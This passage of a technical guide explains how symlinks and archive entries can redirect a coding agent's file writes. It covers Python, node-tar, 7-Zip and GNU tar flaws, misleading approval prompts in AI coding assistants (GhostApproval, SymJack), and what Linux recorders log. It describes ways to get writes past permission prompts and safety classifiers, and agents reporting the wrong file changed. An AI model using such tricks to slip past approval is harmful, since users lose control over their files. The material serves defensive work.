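The second command prints each link's mode, object ID, stage number and path. Ana can put an object ID into the third command to see where that link points. She should then run realpath on each link, because its target may pass through another link. Links to tracked files usually need little attention, since a write through them will appear in the diff. Links to ignored files, to .git or to places outside the repository should have a reason to exist, and Ana may want to block writes through them. Submodules have their own lists of files, so she should repeat the commands in each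 one.

For an unfamiliar repository, it is better to do this before any links exist on disk. The command `git clone --no-checkout` downloads the history without creating the working files, and `git ls-tree -r HEAD` then lists every path with its mode. Submodules appear there with mode 160000.

After the session, git diff --raw followed by the saved commit ID prints the old and new mode of each changed file. Some combinations deserve a closer look:

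| Old mode | New mode | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 000000 | 120000 | Somebody added a link |
| 120000 | 120000 | The link has a different target |
| 100644 | 120000 | A link replaced an ordinary file, so later writes to that name may go elsewhere |
| 120000 | 100644 | An ordinary file replaced a link, perhaps because a program saved by renaming |
| 100644 | 100755 | The file became executable |

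In an ordinary diff, a change to a symbolic link's target looks like an edit to a one-line text file, and only the mode 120000 shows that the line is a path. Review software could flag every change in which the old or new mode is 120000 and print the old and new targets in full.

The list of modes omits a new link until somebody adds it to the index, and git status lists the link by name without identifying it as a link. Running find . -type l before and after the session and comparing the results reveals new links, although in a pnpm project it will also list thousands of harmless links in node_modules. On a file system without symlinks, find misses the tracked links because they are plain files there, but git ls-files still lists them with mode 120000. Changes to the executable bit can be missing too. Some file systems lose this bit, according to Git's documentation, and Git ignores it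 when core.fileMode is false.

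## Archive extraction: when a listed file name is not where the data lands

Git creates symlinks when it checks out a repository, and archive tools can create them when they unpack a tar or ZIP file. Coding agents trigger a lot of unpacking when they install dependencies, because package managers deliver most of them as archives. An archive contains entries, each with a name and usually some data, and the unpacking program writes them to disk in order. Some entries can be links, so an early entry can change where a later entry's data is written.

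### How one entry redirects another

Each entry in a tar archive has a type. A symlink entry stores a name and a target, which can be any path. A hard-link entry stores a name and the name of another file, normally one from earlier in the archive, and the extracting program gives that file a second name. ZIP has no link type, so Unix tools mark an entry as a symlink in its stored file mode and store the target as the entry's contents. Python's zipfile module ignores the mark and writes a small text file, so the same ZIP can produce a link with one tool and a text file with another.

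Suppose Ana's project is a website that keeps its images in public/img. Her agent unpacks icons.tar into the project's vendor directory, and the archive contains two entries:

| Order | Name in the archive | Type | What happens on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | img | symlink to ../public/img | vendor/img now leads to public/img |
| 2 | img/logo.png | ordinary file | The data goes to public/img/logo.png |

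The extraction log lists img and img/logo.png, which both look as though they belong in vendor. The agent reports that it unpacked the icons into vendor, but the website's own logo has changed. If the logo entry had come before the link entry, the program would have created an ordinary directory called img and put the new logo there. The link entry would then have conflicted with that directory.

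A name such as ../public/img/logo.png would cause a different fault, usually called path traversal. The name itself leads out of vendor, so a program can detect the problem from the name alone. GNU tar refuses such names by default. To detect link following, the program has to check what is on the disk when it reaches each entry, including links that existed before it started.

A log of entry names therefore doesn't reliably show where the data was written. `tar -xv` prints each entry's name as it extracts it, and `tar -t` lists the names without extracting anything, but neither shows where a link would redirect the data. By default, GNU tar also prints the stored name even when an option such as `--strip-components` has removed leading directories from the path it writes to.

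The list can even be incomplete. Coopersmith (2026), in *GNU tar*, passed on a report that tar reads certain malformed entries differently when listing an archive than when extracting it, so extraction could create files missing from the list. Another program, bsdtar, extracted the same files it listed. Linux distributions have since released fixes for CVE-2026-5704, but a list made before extraction still only describes the archive, and confirming what the program wrote requires checking the disk.

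### Python's tarfile module

The extractall function in Python's standard library unpacks a whole tar archive. For many years it followed any name or link in the archive, even out of the destination directory. The fault has been listed since 2007 as CVE-2007-4559, but the documentation already warned users to inspect untrusted archives before extracting them, so one could argue that Python was working as described.

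Viktorin (2023), in *PEP 706*, the proposal that changed this behaviour, considered that argument irrelevant. The documentation didn't explain what to inspect, and many programmers skipped the inspection or did it wrongly. To inspect the list of entries correctly, a program has to work out how each entry, including every link, would change the file system before it creates any of them. Viktorin concluded that ordinary users could not be expected to do this.

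PEP 706 added filters, which can change or refuse an entry just before Python extracts it. Python provides three:

| Filter | Where an entry may go | Links |
|---|---|---|
| fully_trusted | Anywhere the archive specifies | Creates them as given |
| tar | Only inside the destination, after following symlinks | Allows links that lead outside |
| data | Only inside the destination, after following symlinks | Refuses absolute targets and targets outside the destination |

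If the programmer doesn't choose a filter, Python 3.12 and 3.13 print a warning and extract the archive unfiltered, while Python 3.14 uses the data filter. An agent's script that doesn't specify a filter can therefore be safe on Ana's computer and unsafe on a server with an older Python.

Python runs the filter on each entry immediately before extracting it, so the check takes account of links that earlier entries have created. Viktorin acknowledged that this prevents an exact dry run, so an agent can't get a reliable list of destinations from tarfile to show Ana before extracting. Python can also refuse an entry partway through extraction, and it leaves the files it has already written. If the agent reports only "extraction failed", Ana might wrongly assume that nothing changed.

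### The 2025 and 2026 tarfile flaws

In June 2025, Python's *Multiple CVEs (1 CRITICAL, 3 HIGH, 1 MODERATE) affecting the tarfile module* disclosed five flaws in the new protection. The most serious, CVE-2025-4517, allowed an archive to write outside the destination even when the data filter was in use. OSV's *CVE-2025-4517* (2025) rates it 9.4 out of 10.

The filter and the kernel resolved the same path to different locations. The filter checked each entry with Python's realpath function, which by default ignored most errors. When realpath couldn't examine part of a path, it left that part as written, so its result could still contain symlinks. The filter treated the result as fully resolved and accepted it as inside the destination. When Python then wrote the file, the kernel resolved the path again, followed the remaining symlinks and ended up outside the destination.

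Langa, Viktorin and colleagues fixed this in *gh-135034* by adding a mode called ALLOW_MISSING to realpath. In this mode, realpath still accepts a path whose last parts don't exist yet, as it must when a program creates files, but it reports every other error. The MCP Filesystem server's error handler had made a similar mistake, which the resolve_inside algorithm avoids.

The other four flaws came from different parts of the extraction:

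| Flaw | What it allowed | What Python does now |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-4138 | Creating symlinks outside the destination | Simplifies the text of each link's target before checking it |
| CVE-2025-4330 | Links to places outside the destination, despite the filter | Runs the filter again when it replaces a link with a copy of another entry |
| CVE-2024-12718 | Changing dates or permissions on files outside | Checks each directory again before setting its details at the end |
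| CVE-2025-4435 | Extracting entries that the filter had refused, if the program had chosen to ignore errors | Skips refused entries |

CVE-2024-12718 shows why the order of extraction steps matters. Python sets directories' dates and permissions last, because writing files into a directory would change its date again. By then, a later archive entry may have replaced the directory with something else, so checking it when Python first created it was not enough.

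The fix for CVE-2025-4138 simplifies link targets by removing any ".." from the middle of them. Anyone comparing an archive with the extracted files may therefore find that a link's target has changed, and Python's documentation warns that the changed link may lead somewhere else.

Python's developers also had to correct the advisory. It listed only Python 3.12 and later as affected, but they had added the filters to older versions too. Within half an hour, they replaced the sample code meant for people who couldn't upgrade. The original sample checked hard links but not symlinks, so anyone who copied it should compare it with the corrected version.

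Three more flaws followed in 2026. At the start of June, Ulbrych (2026), in *[CVE-2026-7774] tarfile.data_filter path traversal bypass allows writing outside the extraction directory*, announced that unusual link entries could still redirect later entries. Later that month, Python's *[CVE-2026-11940] tarfile extraction filter bypass allows escaping the destination directory* (2026) reported that a fix from the year before was incomplete. Python checked a relative symlink at one place in the directory tree and then created it at another, so a target that was inside the destination during the check could be outside it once the link was created.

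The August flaw was milder. Python checked an entry's resolved path but used the unresolved name to create its parent directories, and that name could leave the destination directory and come back. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-19672* (2026), the archive could create only empty directories outside the destination, and the data still went to the right place. The attacker also had to know the destination directory's name, so a directory with a random name was not affected.

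The data filter is far better than no filter, because without one, Python lets an archive write anywhere the user can. But eight flaws in fifteen months are enough reason not to rely on it alone.

### node-tar's directory cache and link targets

npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, unpacks packages with a library called node-tar. The library's developers aim to refuse any file whose location a symlink would change, according to CIRCL's *Arbitrary File Creation/Overwrite via insufficient symlink protection due to directory cache poisoning* (2021). To avoid checking the same directory for every file in it, node-tar remembered the directories it had created.

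An archive could contain a directory and then a symlink with the same name. node-tar replaced the directory with the link, but its cache still listed the path as a directory, so it skipped the symlink check and wrote later files through the link. This bug, CVE-2021-32803, closely resembles the outdated-cache bug that Git's developers had fixed a few months earlier. NVD's *CVE-2021-32803* (2021) lists 3.2.3, 4.4.15, 5.0.7 and 6.1.2 as the fixed versions.

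The first fix missed some spellings of a name, and the developers had to fix the cache twice more before the end of August 2021. In one case, the cache treated a backslash as a directory separator, although it is an ordinary character in a Unix file name. In the other, the cache could mishandle two Unicode forms of a name. npm advises users to install a fixed version rather than try to clean up archives themselves. For those who can't upgrade, it offers a short filter that refuses symlinks.

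That filter would not have fully protected against later flaws, because it lets hard links through. In January 2026, OSV's *GHSA-8qq5-rm4j-mr97* (2026) reported that node-tar up to version 7.5.2 failed to sanitize the targets of both symlinks and hard links. OSV's *GHSA-34x7-hfp2-rc4v* (2026), from later that month, concerns a hard link to a file outside the extraction directory. Later writes to the link would change that outside file. Version 7.5.7 fixed this flaw.

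In March, OSV's *GHSA-9ppj-qmqm-q256* (2026) added a case in which a link target starting with a Windows drive letter led outside the extraction directory. Users are therefore better off with the newest release than with 7.5.7. An extraction program has to check both where a link points, which these advisories concern, and whether a directory is still a directory, which the 2021 advisories concerned.

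### Links that 7-Zip converts for Windows

When 7-Zip, a widely used archive program for Windows, unpacks a ZIP file that contains Linux symlinks, it has to convert them to Windows ones. In *diffing 7zip for cve 2025 11001*, pacbypass (2025) compared the code before and after a fix and traced CVE-2025-11001 to this conversion.

Linux and Windows write absolute paths differently, so a link target that is relative by Linux rules can be absolute on Windows. A program should therefore check the target after converting it, using the rules of the system where it will create the link.

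INCIBE's *CVE-2025-11001* (2025) describes a 7-Zip flaw that misdirects writes. Symlinks in a ZIP file could lead the program into unintended directories, and an attacker could use this to run code. The flaw's official title calls it remote code execution, and INCIBE classifies it as path traversal, not link following. AhnLab's *7-Zip Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-11001)* gives 25.00 as the fixed version, but 25.01 is the better minimum because it fixed another fault in how 7-Zip handles links.

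### The dispute over GNU tar

CVE-2025-45582, a GNU tar vulnerability published in July 2025, involves two archives. The first creates a symlink to a directory elsewhere, and the second contains a file whose path passes through that symlink. If someone unpacks both into the same directory, the second can overwrite a file outside it.

A GNU tar maintainer replied that the program was working as documented. The manual already explained this exact danger and advised users to unpack each untrusted archive into its own empty directory. The maintainer conceded that tar was perhaps too easy to misuse and planned to improve it, but did not promise to make every misuse safe. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-45582* still treats the behaviour as a flaw. It gives a score of 5.6 out of 10, compared with 4.1 in the original record, and repeats the manual's advice.

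The maintainer was right about the manual, but the rule of using an empty directory for each archive only works if somebody knows they are unpacking two archives. GCVE's *GHSA-f93m-9mq4-2fjj* (2025) gives the example of an installer that automatically unpacks two dependencies from untrusted tar files. A person or agent who runs that installer types one command and cannot choose an empty directory for each archive.

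A November 2025 change to GNU tar, *Use openat2 to jailify the extraction directory*, uses the RESOLVE_BENEATH flag to stop extraction from following a link out of the working directory, whether the link came from an archive or was already there. In the change's test, the first of two archives unpacks normally, the second fails with an error, and the files outside the working directory stay unchanged.

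According to the revised manual, users may unpack several untrusted archives one after another into a directory that started out empty, but the protection covers only tar itself. The first archive's link remains on disk, and an editor, a build script or an agent's shell command that runs later will normally follow it.

GNU tar 1.35 doesn't include this protection, but some distributions have added it to their 1.35 packages, as Oracle's *ELSA-2026-0002* (2026) did in January. Oracle's *ELSA-2026-61586-0* (2026), from September, fixes another flaw, which allowed hard links to bypass the --one-top-level option. That option is supposed to keep an archive's contents in one directory.

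### One install command, many writes

When an agent installs a project's dependencies, it might report only "ran npm install" or "installed 3 packages", although the package manager may have unpacked hundreds of archives and written tens of thousands of files. The agent didn't choose the file names, and the containment check in its editing tool didn't cover these writes. If an archive redirected one of them, the agent would have no record of it to report.

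Git helps little here because most projects configure it to ignore node_modules and similar directories. It would show a redirected write only if the write reached a tracked file, such as Ana's logo.

Installing a package can also run code from it. The Python project says the 2025 flaws make little difference when installing source distributions, which the user's computer has to build, because the build can already run any code in the package. A strict filter protects an agent that unpacks such a package to read it, but once the agent starts the build, only a sandbox around the whole command can limit where the build writes.

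Links left by an archive can also redirect the agent's later edits. If an archive leaves vendor/img as a link to public/img and the agent edits vendor/img/style.css an hour later, the edit changes public/img/style.css, but the agent's summary names the vendor path. The agent should therefore check for new links after every installation, not only at the end of a session.

### Unpacking an archive safely

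If the agent unpacks an archive itself, it can avoid most of these problems by separating the extraction from the project. The Python code below refuses all links and then lists what is on the disk:

```python
import os, stat, tarfile, tempfile

def no_links(member, path):
    if member.issym() or member.islnk():
        raise tarfile.FilterError(f"link refused: {member.name!r}")
    return tarfile.data_filter(member, path)

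dest = tempfile.mkdtemp(dir="/home/ana/project")
with tarfile.open("icons.tar") as archive:
    archive.extractall(dest, filter=no_links)

for folder, dirs, files in os.walk(dest):
    for name in dirs + files:
        full = os.path.join(folder, name)
        info = os.lstat(full)
        print(stat.filemode(info.st_mode), info.st_nlink,
              info.st_size, repr(os.path.relpath(full, dest)))
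```

1. **Start with an empty directory.** The mkdtemp function creates a new directory with a random name that only Ana's account can open. There are no old links in it, and an archive can't predict its name. Each archive should have its own. Other programs running under Ana's account can still change the directory, and tarfile doesn't protect against this, so the agent shouldn't run other project commands at the same time. An extraction program that opens each directory from the last would remove that restriction.

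2. **Refuse links, or create them last.** Many archives of data or images contain no links, so refusing them costs nothing. For archives that do need them, a program can write all the ordinary files first and create the links afterwards, so that no file passes through a link from the same archive. It should check each target against the finished directory and refuse any link whose own name passes through another link. GNU tar delays some links in this way. A program can also copy the linked file's contents, which the Python Enhancement Proposals allow for source distributions.

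3. **List what appeared.** The last part of the code reads the disk without following links, so it would find a file that the archive's listing had omitted. It also shows when two entries became one file. A tar archive may contain the same name twice, in which case the later entry normally replaces the earlier one, and on most Macs README and Readme would be one file too.

4. **Move the result into place.** The agent can rename the whole directory to a name that isn't in use, such as vendor/icons. Copying the files one by one into an existing directory would be riskier, because that directory may contain links of its own.

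If the filter rejects an entry, the agent should delete the temporary directory and name the rejected entry in its report. Otherwise, the agent can report the archive's name and checksum, the final directory, and the number of files and links in it, and attach a full list of those files and links.

The list covers only the new directory, so it omits any file written elsewhere because of a flaw in the extraction program. The agent should therefore run the extraction in a sandbox that can write only to the temporary directory, so that the operating system blocks a misdirected write even if the filter allowed it.

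## What an approval prompt should show when the path is a link

A coding agent's software asks the user for approval before many writes. The prompt can name the wrong file for the same reasons a change summary can, but it appears before the write, so the user can still refuse. In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* reported that six coding assistants could write through a link in a project to a file outside it while showing the user at most the link's name. The companies that make the assistants disagreed about whether this was a fault in their products.

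### What the companies did

All dates are in 2026, and the outcomes are those at publication on 8 July.

| Product | Wiz's report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 March | Fix on 27 May in language server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Cursor | 27 February | Fix in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | 26 February | Fix on 22 May, CVE number pending |
| Augment | 12 and 14 February | Acknowledgement on 24 February, no fix |
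| Windsurf | 2 March | Acknowledgement on 23 June, no fix |
| Claude Code | 14 February | Rejection on 15 February as outside the threat model |

Amazon's language server, the background program behind its assistant in several editors, normally updates itself, and reloading the editor starts the update. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists the first fixed plugin versions as 2.20 for Visual Studio Code, 4.3 for JetBrains and 2.7.4 for Eclipse, and gives no workaround.

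Wiz dates Cursor's fix to 5 June, but The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) reports that version 3.0 came out on 2 April. The official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, also describes a different failure from the one Wiz saw. In Wiz's test, Cursor showed the link's path and wrote to the target after the user clicked Accept. In NVD's description, Cursor tried to resolve the path and, if that failed, used the original path and wrote without asking. Ravia's *DuneSlide* (2026) credits Cato AI Labs with discovering this flaw, so two teams may have found it in different ways.

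Wiz classified part of its finding as CWE-451, which covers user interfaces that misrepresent critical information. The two public records instead use classes for following links. OSV's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists Amazon's flaw under CWE-61, and NVD lists Cursor's under CWE-59. The records are good evidence that the companies changed where their tools can write, but they don't show what the prompts now display.

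A fix in one product also doesn't cover a company's other tools. *SymJack* (Utevsky, 2026), published on 26 May by the security firm Adversa AI, describes a related problem in several command-line agents, whose prompts for shell commands showed the text of the command but not the file it would change. Google, which had just fixed Antigravity, declined the report about its command-line tools because it regarded an explicit approval as intended behaviour. Cursor closed the report as a duplicate of an earlier one about symlinks, and xAI and GitHub had not replied by publication.

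*GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) advised Augment and Windsurf users to watch for updates. These users should assume the fault remains until the companies announce a fix.

### Where Claude Code stands

On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that Claude Code's edit prompts had included a symlink warning since version 2.1.32, released on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. Anthropic said it had added the warning after an internal review. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. The release notes don't settle the matter, because the copy in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.32* doesn't mention a symlink warning. Anthropic and Wiz agree about the current terminal program, which, according to Wiz, has resolved symlinks and warned before writes to sensitive files since version 2.1.173.

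Approval prompts for shell commands changed later than those for edits. Utevsky found that version 2.1.128 gave no warning when a copy command would write through a link to one of the agent's own settings files, while 2.1.129 did. The notes in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.129* omit this change too. A user therefore can't rely on release notes to find out what a prompt will show, and has to test the prompt with a harmless link.

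The Visual Studio Code extension apparently didn't get the same change. On 17 November, 송 (2026) reported in *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* that a security researcher had found the old behaviour in version 2.1.322. When a directory in the path was a symlink leading out of the workspace, the extension asked for approval but showed only the path inside the workspace. The terminal program shows the real destination in the same situation. Anthropic closed the researcher's report as informative and did not treat it as a vulnerability.

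This account is second-hand but specific enough to test. It conflicts with Anthropic's documentation, which describes a prompt that names the resolved path in this case. The extension has more than 30 million installations. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the notes for version 2.1.335, from early December, which list dozens of changes to the extension but none to the path in its prompts. Anthropic has left prompt changes out of its notes before, so this is only weak evidence that the problem remains. Until Anthropic confirms a fix, users can run realpath on the path in the prompt before they approve it, as the researcher recommends, and refuse if the result is somewhere unexpected.

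### Does approval make the user responsible?

In its reply to Wiz, Anthropic said that Claude Code is not meant to defend against a harmful link if the user has trusted the directory and then approved the edit. Users confirm that they trust a directory when they start Claude Code in it, and they approve the particular edit later. Wiz answered that consent requires accurate information, so a user who sees the wrong destination has not agreed to the real one.

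The argument from trust has some merit. If Ana trusts a hostile repository, she will probably also let the agent run its build scripts. Outside a sandbox, those scripts can change any file her account can change, even without a link. A more accurate prompt would not protect her from those changes.

But trusting a project is different from agreeing to changes elsewhere on the computer. Ana trusted /home/ana/project, and the file at risk is outside it. She also decides once, while the project keeps changing. The researcher in 송's report pointed out that Git can deliver a new link the next time somebody synchronises a shared repository, long after they trusted the directory. Not all companies think that trust ends their responsibility, either. AWS fixed the other flaw in Amazon's bulletin, CVE-2026-12957, even though it worked only if the user had trusted the workspace.

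If Ana approves a prompt that names reports/june.txt, she has agreed to a change to the file she believes that name refers to. The software already has to resolve the path for its containment check, so showing the result in the prompt takes almost no extra work. Ana could check the path herself, but she would have to do it for every prompt.

For the extension, according to 송, Anthropic went further and replied that the prompt itself was a sufficient safeguard and that the details in it were not part of the security control. That is hard to reconcile with how Anthropic designs its prompts elsewhere. According to its documentation, Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow, a rule that makes sense only if the details matter. In April 2026, Anthropic also changed how Claude Code's transcript displays certain multi-line commands, "closing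 a UI-spoofing vector". Although this change affected the transcript and not the prompt, Anthropic was treating an incomplete display as a security problem.

The researcher asked why Claude Code requests approval before following a link out of a workspace, if opening the workspace means accepting its links.

Anthropic does accept some symlink faults as vulnerabilities. In one, CVE-2026-39861, Claude Code followed a link out of the workspace without prompting the user, according to GitLab. Anthropic seems to treat a missing prompt as its own fault but a misleading one as the user's problem. It also told Adversa that its bug-reporting programme excludes symlinks used to get past permission prompts, although the November researcher could not find such an exclusion in the public guidelines. An exclusion like this determines which reports Anthropic handles as security bugs, but does not affect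 whether the prompt shows the user the right file.

Wiz also noted that most of the vendors, including Amazon, Google and Cursor, had treated the problem as a vulnerability. This is less persuasive than it seems, because Google rejected Adversa's report and the published CVE records are about link following.

Wiz has the better argument about the prompt, though Anthropic has a fair point that any prompt can do little in a hostile project. Neither Wiz nor Adversa tested how users respond to a better prompt, so it's unclear how many would refuse a write after seeing the real destination. Some would no doubt click Yes anyway, but an accurate prompt at least gives the others a reason to stop.

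### A prompt before the write and an undo button after it

In Wiz's tests, Windsurf changed the file before its Accept and Reject buttons appeared, and Amazon Q Developer offered an Undo button after writing. Buttons like these can look much like a permission prompt, but they appear too late for the user to prevent the write.

A prompt leaves the file unchanged until Ana answers, even if she closes the window. With an undo button, the new text is already on the disk and stays there if she does nothing. Before she undoes the edit, a development server might restart with the new settings, or a backup program might copy the file to another machine. Undoing the edit restores the old text but doesn't reverse those effects.

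Links can also make an undo go wrong. Suppose notes.txt is a link to config/settings.ini, and the agent changes settings.ini by writing in place through the link. If the undo function then restores the old text by renaming a temporary copy over notes.txt, it replaces the link with an ordinary file containing the old settings, and settings.ini keeps the agent's version. An undo function needs to save the resolved path at the time of the write and restore the file there.

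Undo is still useful for ordinary edits because it interrupts less than a prompt, and Git usually has another copy if the file is tracked. A sensible rule would let the agent write before asking only when the resolved path is in the workspace and Ana has already agreed to edits there. Otherwise, the agent should wait for her answer. The labels should also show whether the file has already changed. If it has, "Keep" and "Undo" are more accurate than "Accept" and "Reject".

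### What to put in the prompt

Suppose that in Ana's project, reports is a symlink to /home/ana/shared/reports, and the agent wants to edit reports/june.txt. A good prompt would look like this:

```
Edit a file OUTSIDE the workspace?

Requested path:   reports/june.txt
File to change:   /home/ana/shared/reports/june.txt
Link followed:    reports -> /home/ana/shared/reports
Workspace:        /home/ana/project

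[ Allow once ]    [ Deny ]
```

Ana needs the requested path to connect the prompt with the task she gave the agent, and the resolved path to decide whether to allow the write. The line about the link explains why the two paths differ. If they are the same, one line is enough. The software should work out these lines itself, not copy them from the model's description of the edit.

The prompt should show the resolved path even when it is inside the workspace, because a workspace can contain files that control the agent itself. Utevsky found that GitHub's Copilot command-line tool warned about links that led outside the workspace but not about links to targets inside it. When Copilot did warn, it printed the link's name or its absolute path. If notes.txt is a link, the absolute path /home/ana/project/notes.txt still names the link, not the file that would change.

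The warning also has to be where people will read it. For some sensitive files outside the project, Claude Code 2.1.129 named the real directory only in the label of the option that allowed access permanently. Someone who chose the plain Yes could easily have missed it. The prompt should show the destination in its main text, wrap a long path instead of cutting out the middle, and print invisible characters in a readable form.

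If the software can't resolve the path, it should refuse the write or state that the destination is unknown. It should never show the requested path as though it were the resolved one. Cursor's flaw shows the danger of writing to a path that the software couldn't resolve. For a new file, the prompt can show the path that the resolve_inside algorithm returns. For an existing file, it should also mention any other hard links to the file, as a change summary should.

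An option such as "allow for this session" should apply to the resolved file or directory that the prompt displays, because an approval saved under the link's name could cover a different file if the link is later pointed elsewhere.

### The same information for shell commands

An agent can edit a file with its own tool or with a shell command, and the user needs the same information in both cases. Utevsky recommends treating copies, moves and redirections as ordinary writes, with the same checks on their destinations. This takes more than running realpath on the last argument, because commands treat links differently. If notes.txt is a link to config/settings.ini, the prompt should give these results:

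| Command | What the prompt should list |
|---|---|
| cp draft.txt notes.txt | Changes config/settings.ini through the link |
| echo done >> notes.txt | Changes config/settings.ini through the link |
| mv draft.txt notes.txt | Removes draft.txt and replaces the link with an ordinary file |
| python update.py | Destinations unknown |

For the last command, the software can't reliably predict from the text which files the script will change. The prompt should show this limitation and list the directories the sandbox lets the script change. If there is no sandbox, it should show that the script can change any file Ana can. This is less specific than a list of files, but accurate.

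Many users now see few of these prompts. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code sessions in the terminal and Visual Studio Code have started in auto mode since version 2.1.283. In this mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews many actions instead of the user. A classifier given only notes.txt would lack the same information as a user shown only that name, so the software should give the classifier the resolved path and the workspace boundary too.

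A link can change before the reviewer answers, so the software should resolve the path again after the answer arrives and repeat the question if the destination is different. The link can still change between that check and the write, and closing this gap requires binding the approval to the file object itself.

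## What system recorders log, and what a trustworthy change report should contain

An approval prompt can't list the files that `python update.py` will change, but a recorder that monitors the operating system while the script runs can list most of them afterwards. It also covers installers, build tools and everything else the agent starts. The recorder produces change records, which are low-level entries about single operations, such as opening a file for writing. A program or a language model then turns these records into the change summary that people read.

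The file's identity can be lost at either stage. In 2011 an administrator complained that Linux's logs didn't show which directory a deleted file had been in. Schaufler (2011) replied in a *linux-audit* mailing-list thread that the kernel works with inodes and has no internal concept of a path. Schaufler concluded that the best a recorder can do is save the requested path, the resolved path and the inode number. The table shows what the main recorders keep when a program writes to an existing file.

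| Recorder | Requested path | Resolved path | Device and inode | Mount | Link count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux audit | Yes, sometimes without its directory | No | Yes | No | No |
| inotify | No | Last component only | No | No | No |
| fanotify | No | By a later lookup | From a descriptor, or a file handle instead | Only when mounts change | By a later lookup |
| eBPF at system-call entry | Yes | No | No | No | No |
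| eBPF at a security hook | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| macOS Endpoint Security | No | Yes | Yes | Device number only | Yes |
| Before-and-after snapshot | No | Yes, inside the tree | If saved | If saved | If saved |
| Overlay file system | No | Yes, inside the overlay | Often new numbers | No | Unreliable |

No single recorder fills every column. An agent's own editing tool can fill them all for its own writes, because it has both the requested path and the open file descriptor. Recorders are still needed for writes by any other program the agent runs.

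### A Linux audit event, field by field

Linux's built-in audit system stores one event as several records that share a time stamp and a serial number. Suppose Ana's agent runs update.py, which opens notes.txt, the symlink to config/settings.ini, and changes the text in place. Shortened to the useful fields, the event would look like this:

```
type=SYSCALL syscall=257 success=yes a0=ffffff9c a2=80002 pid=4182 exe="/usr/bin/python3"
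type=CWD     cwd="/home/ana/project"
type=PATH    item=0 name="notes.txt" inode=5077 dev=00:42 nametype=NORMAL
```

The SYSCALL record describes the request and the process that made it. On an ordinary 64-bit PC, call number 257 is openat, and this value of a2 means the program asked for read and write access. The CWD record holds the working directory, and the PATH record describes the file.

According to Mosnacek (2018), the name field in *audit* always contains the text that the program passed to the kernel. The inode number belongs to the file the kernel reached. This record therefore lists the link's name beside the target's number, without showing that they belong to different files. If Ana ran `ls -i notes.txt`, she would get 5010, the link's own number, and could infer from the mismatch that the write went through a link.

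The device number is hexadecimal, so 00:42 is device 66. Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* is a helpful guide to the other fields, but it incorrectly describes fd:00 as the device /dev/fd/0. The value means major number 253 and minor number 0, which is usually a logical volume on a disk. The guide also recommends `find / -inum` with the inode number to look up a file's name. That command searches every mounted file system, so it can return an unrelated file unless it starts at the right mount point and includes `-xdev`.

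An audit event like this one shows that a program opened a file for writing, but not that it wrote anything. The manual page *auditctl(8)* explains that file rules leave out the read and write calls because recording them would overwhelm the logs, and check the options of the open call instead. If a process opened the file before Ana loaded her rules, its later writes leave no record.

A rule for a single file tracks the inode, so it should also catch a write through another hard link. A rule for a directory covers the tree below it, but the manuals differ on mount points. According to *audit.rules(7)*, the watch stops there unless the administrator adds an option, but according to *auditctl(8)*, a directory that was already mounted when the watch began is covered automatically. Such a rule is worth testing by writing a file to the mounted directory and looking for the event.

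The requested path can also lack its directory. In the case that prompted Schaufler's reply, a program opened the directory /tmp/dir and then deleted a file in it, passing only the open directory and the name "file". The log gave the working directory as /tmp, so joining it to the file name would produce /tmp/file instead of /tmp/dir/file. The record for the parent directory had the correct inode number, that of /tmp/dir, but the wrong name, /tmp.

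Mosnacek traced this to how the kernel builds the parent's name. The kernel removes the last component of the path and, if nothing is left, uses the working directory, even if the call started from another directory. Steve Grubb, who maintains Linux's audit tools, wrote in the same thread that rebuilding a path from such a call "goes badly".

This affects the safest way to save a file, which is to open each directory from the previous one. An editing tool that does so passes only june.txt to the final call, so the log would seem to describe /home/ana/project/june.txt instead of reports/june.txt. A careful reader can still identify the directory from the parent's inode number. Mosnacek proposed also logging the directory's path, first in a separate record and later in a new field. To check whether a particular kernel logs this path, an administrator can run `rm -r` on a small test directory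 and read the resulting events.

### inotify and fanotify

Many editors and build tools use inotify, another Linux interface, to notice changed files. A program sets a watch on each directory and receives the type of each event and the name of the affected entry in that directory. When update.py writes through notes.txt, the watch on config reports a change to settings.ini, and the watch on the project directory reports nothing about notes.txt. The event gives the target's name, which is more useful than the link's, but does not identify the link or the process that used it. If a program changed the same file through its second hard link, /home/ana/shared/defaults.ini, the watch on config would not report the change.

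The newer fanotify interface can watch a whole file system and identifies the process that caused each event. According to *fanotify(7)*, an event can identify the file by an open descriptor, from which the program can read the device number, inode number and link count, or by a file system identifier and a file handle, a value that identifies one file on that file system. On common Linux file systems, the handle includes a generation number that changes when an inode number is reused, so a deleted file's handle does not match a new file with the same inode number.

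A program that receives a descriptor normally gets the file's current path from the kernel. If another process has renamed the file since the write, the program gets the new name. The event never contains the path string that the writing program used.

A fanotify mark on a mount covers only access through that mount, so it misses a write to the same file through a bind mount elsewhere. According to Arch Linux's *fanotify mark.2.en*, a mount mark also can't report when a program creates, moves or deletes a file. A mark on the whole file system avoids both problems. By default, the call that sets a mark follows symlinks. If notes.txt is a symlink to settings.ini, a program that asks to watch notes.txt will watch settings.ini instead and won't notice if somebody replaces the link.

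fanotify may merge consecutive events for one file from one process. That does no harm in a list of changed files, although the number of events is then not the number of writes. If events arrive faster than the program reads them, the queue overflows and the kernel sends an overflow event. A summary made from that session has to mention it, because the list may be incomplete.

### eBPF and Endpoint Security

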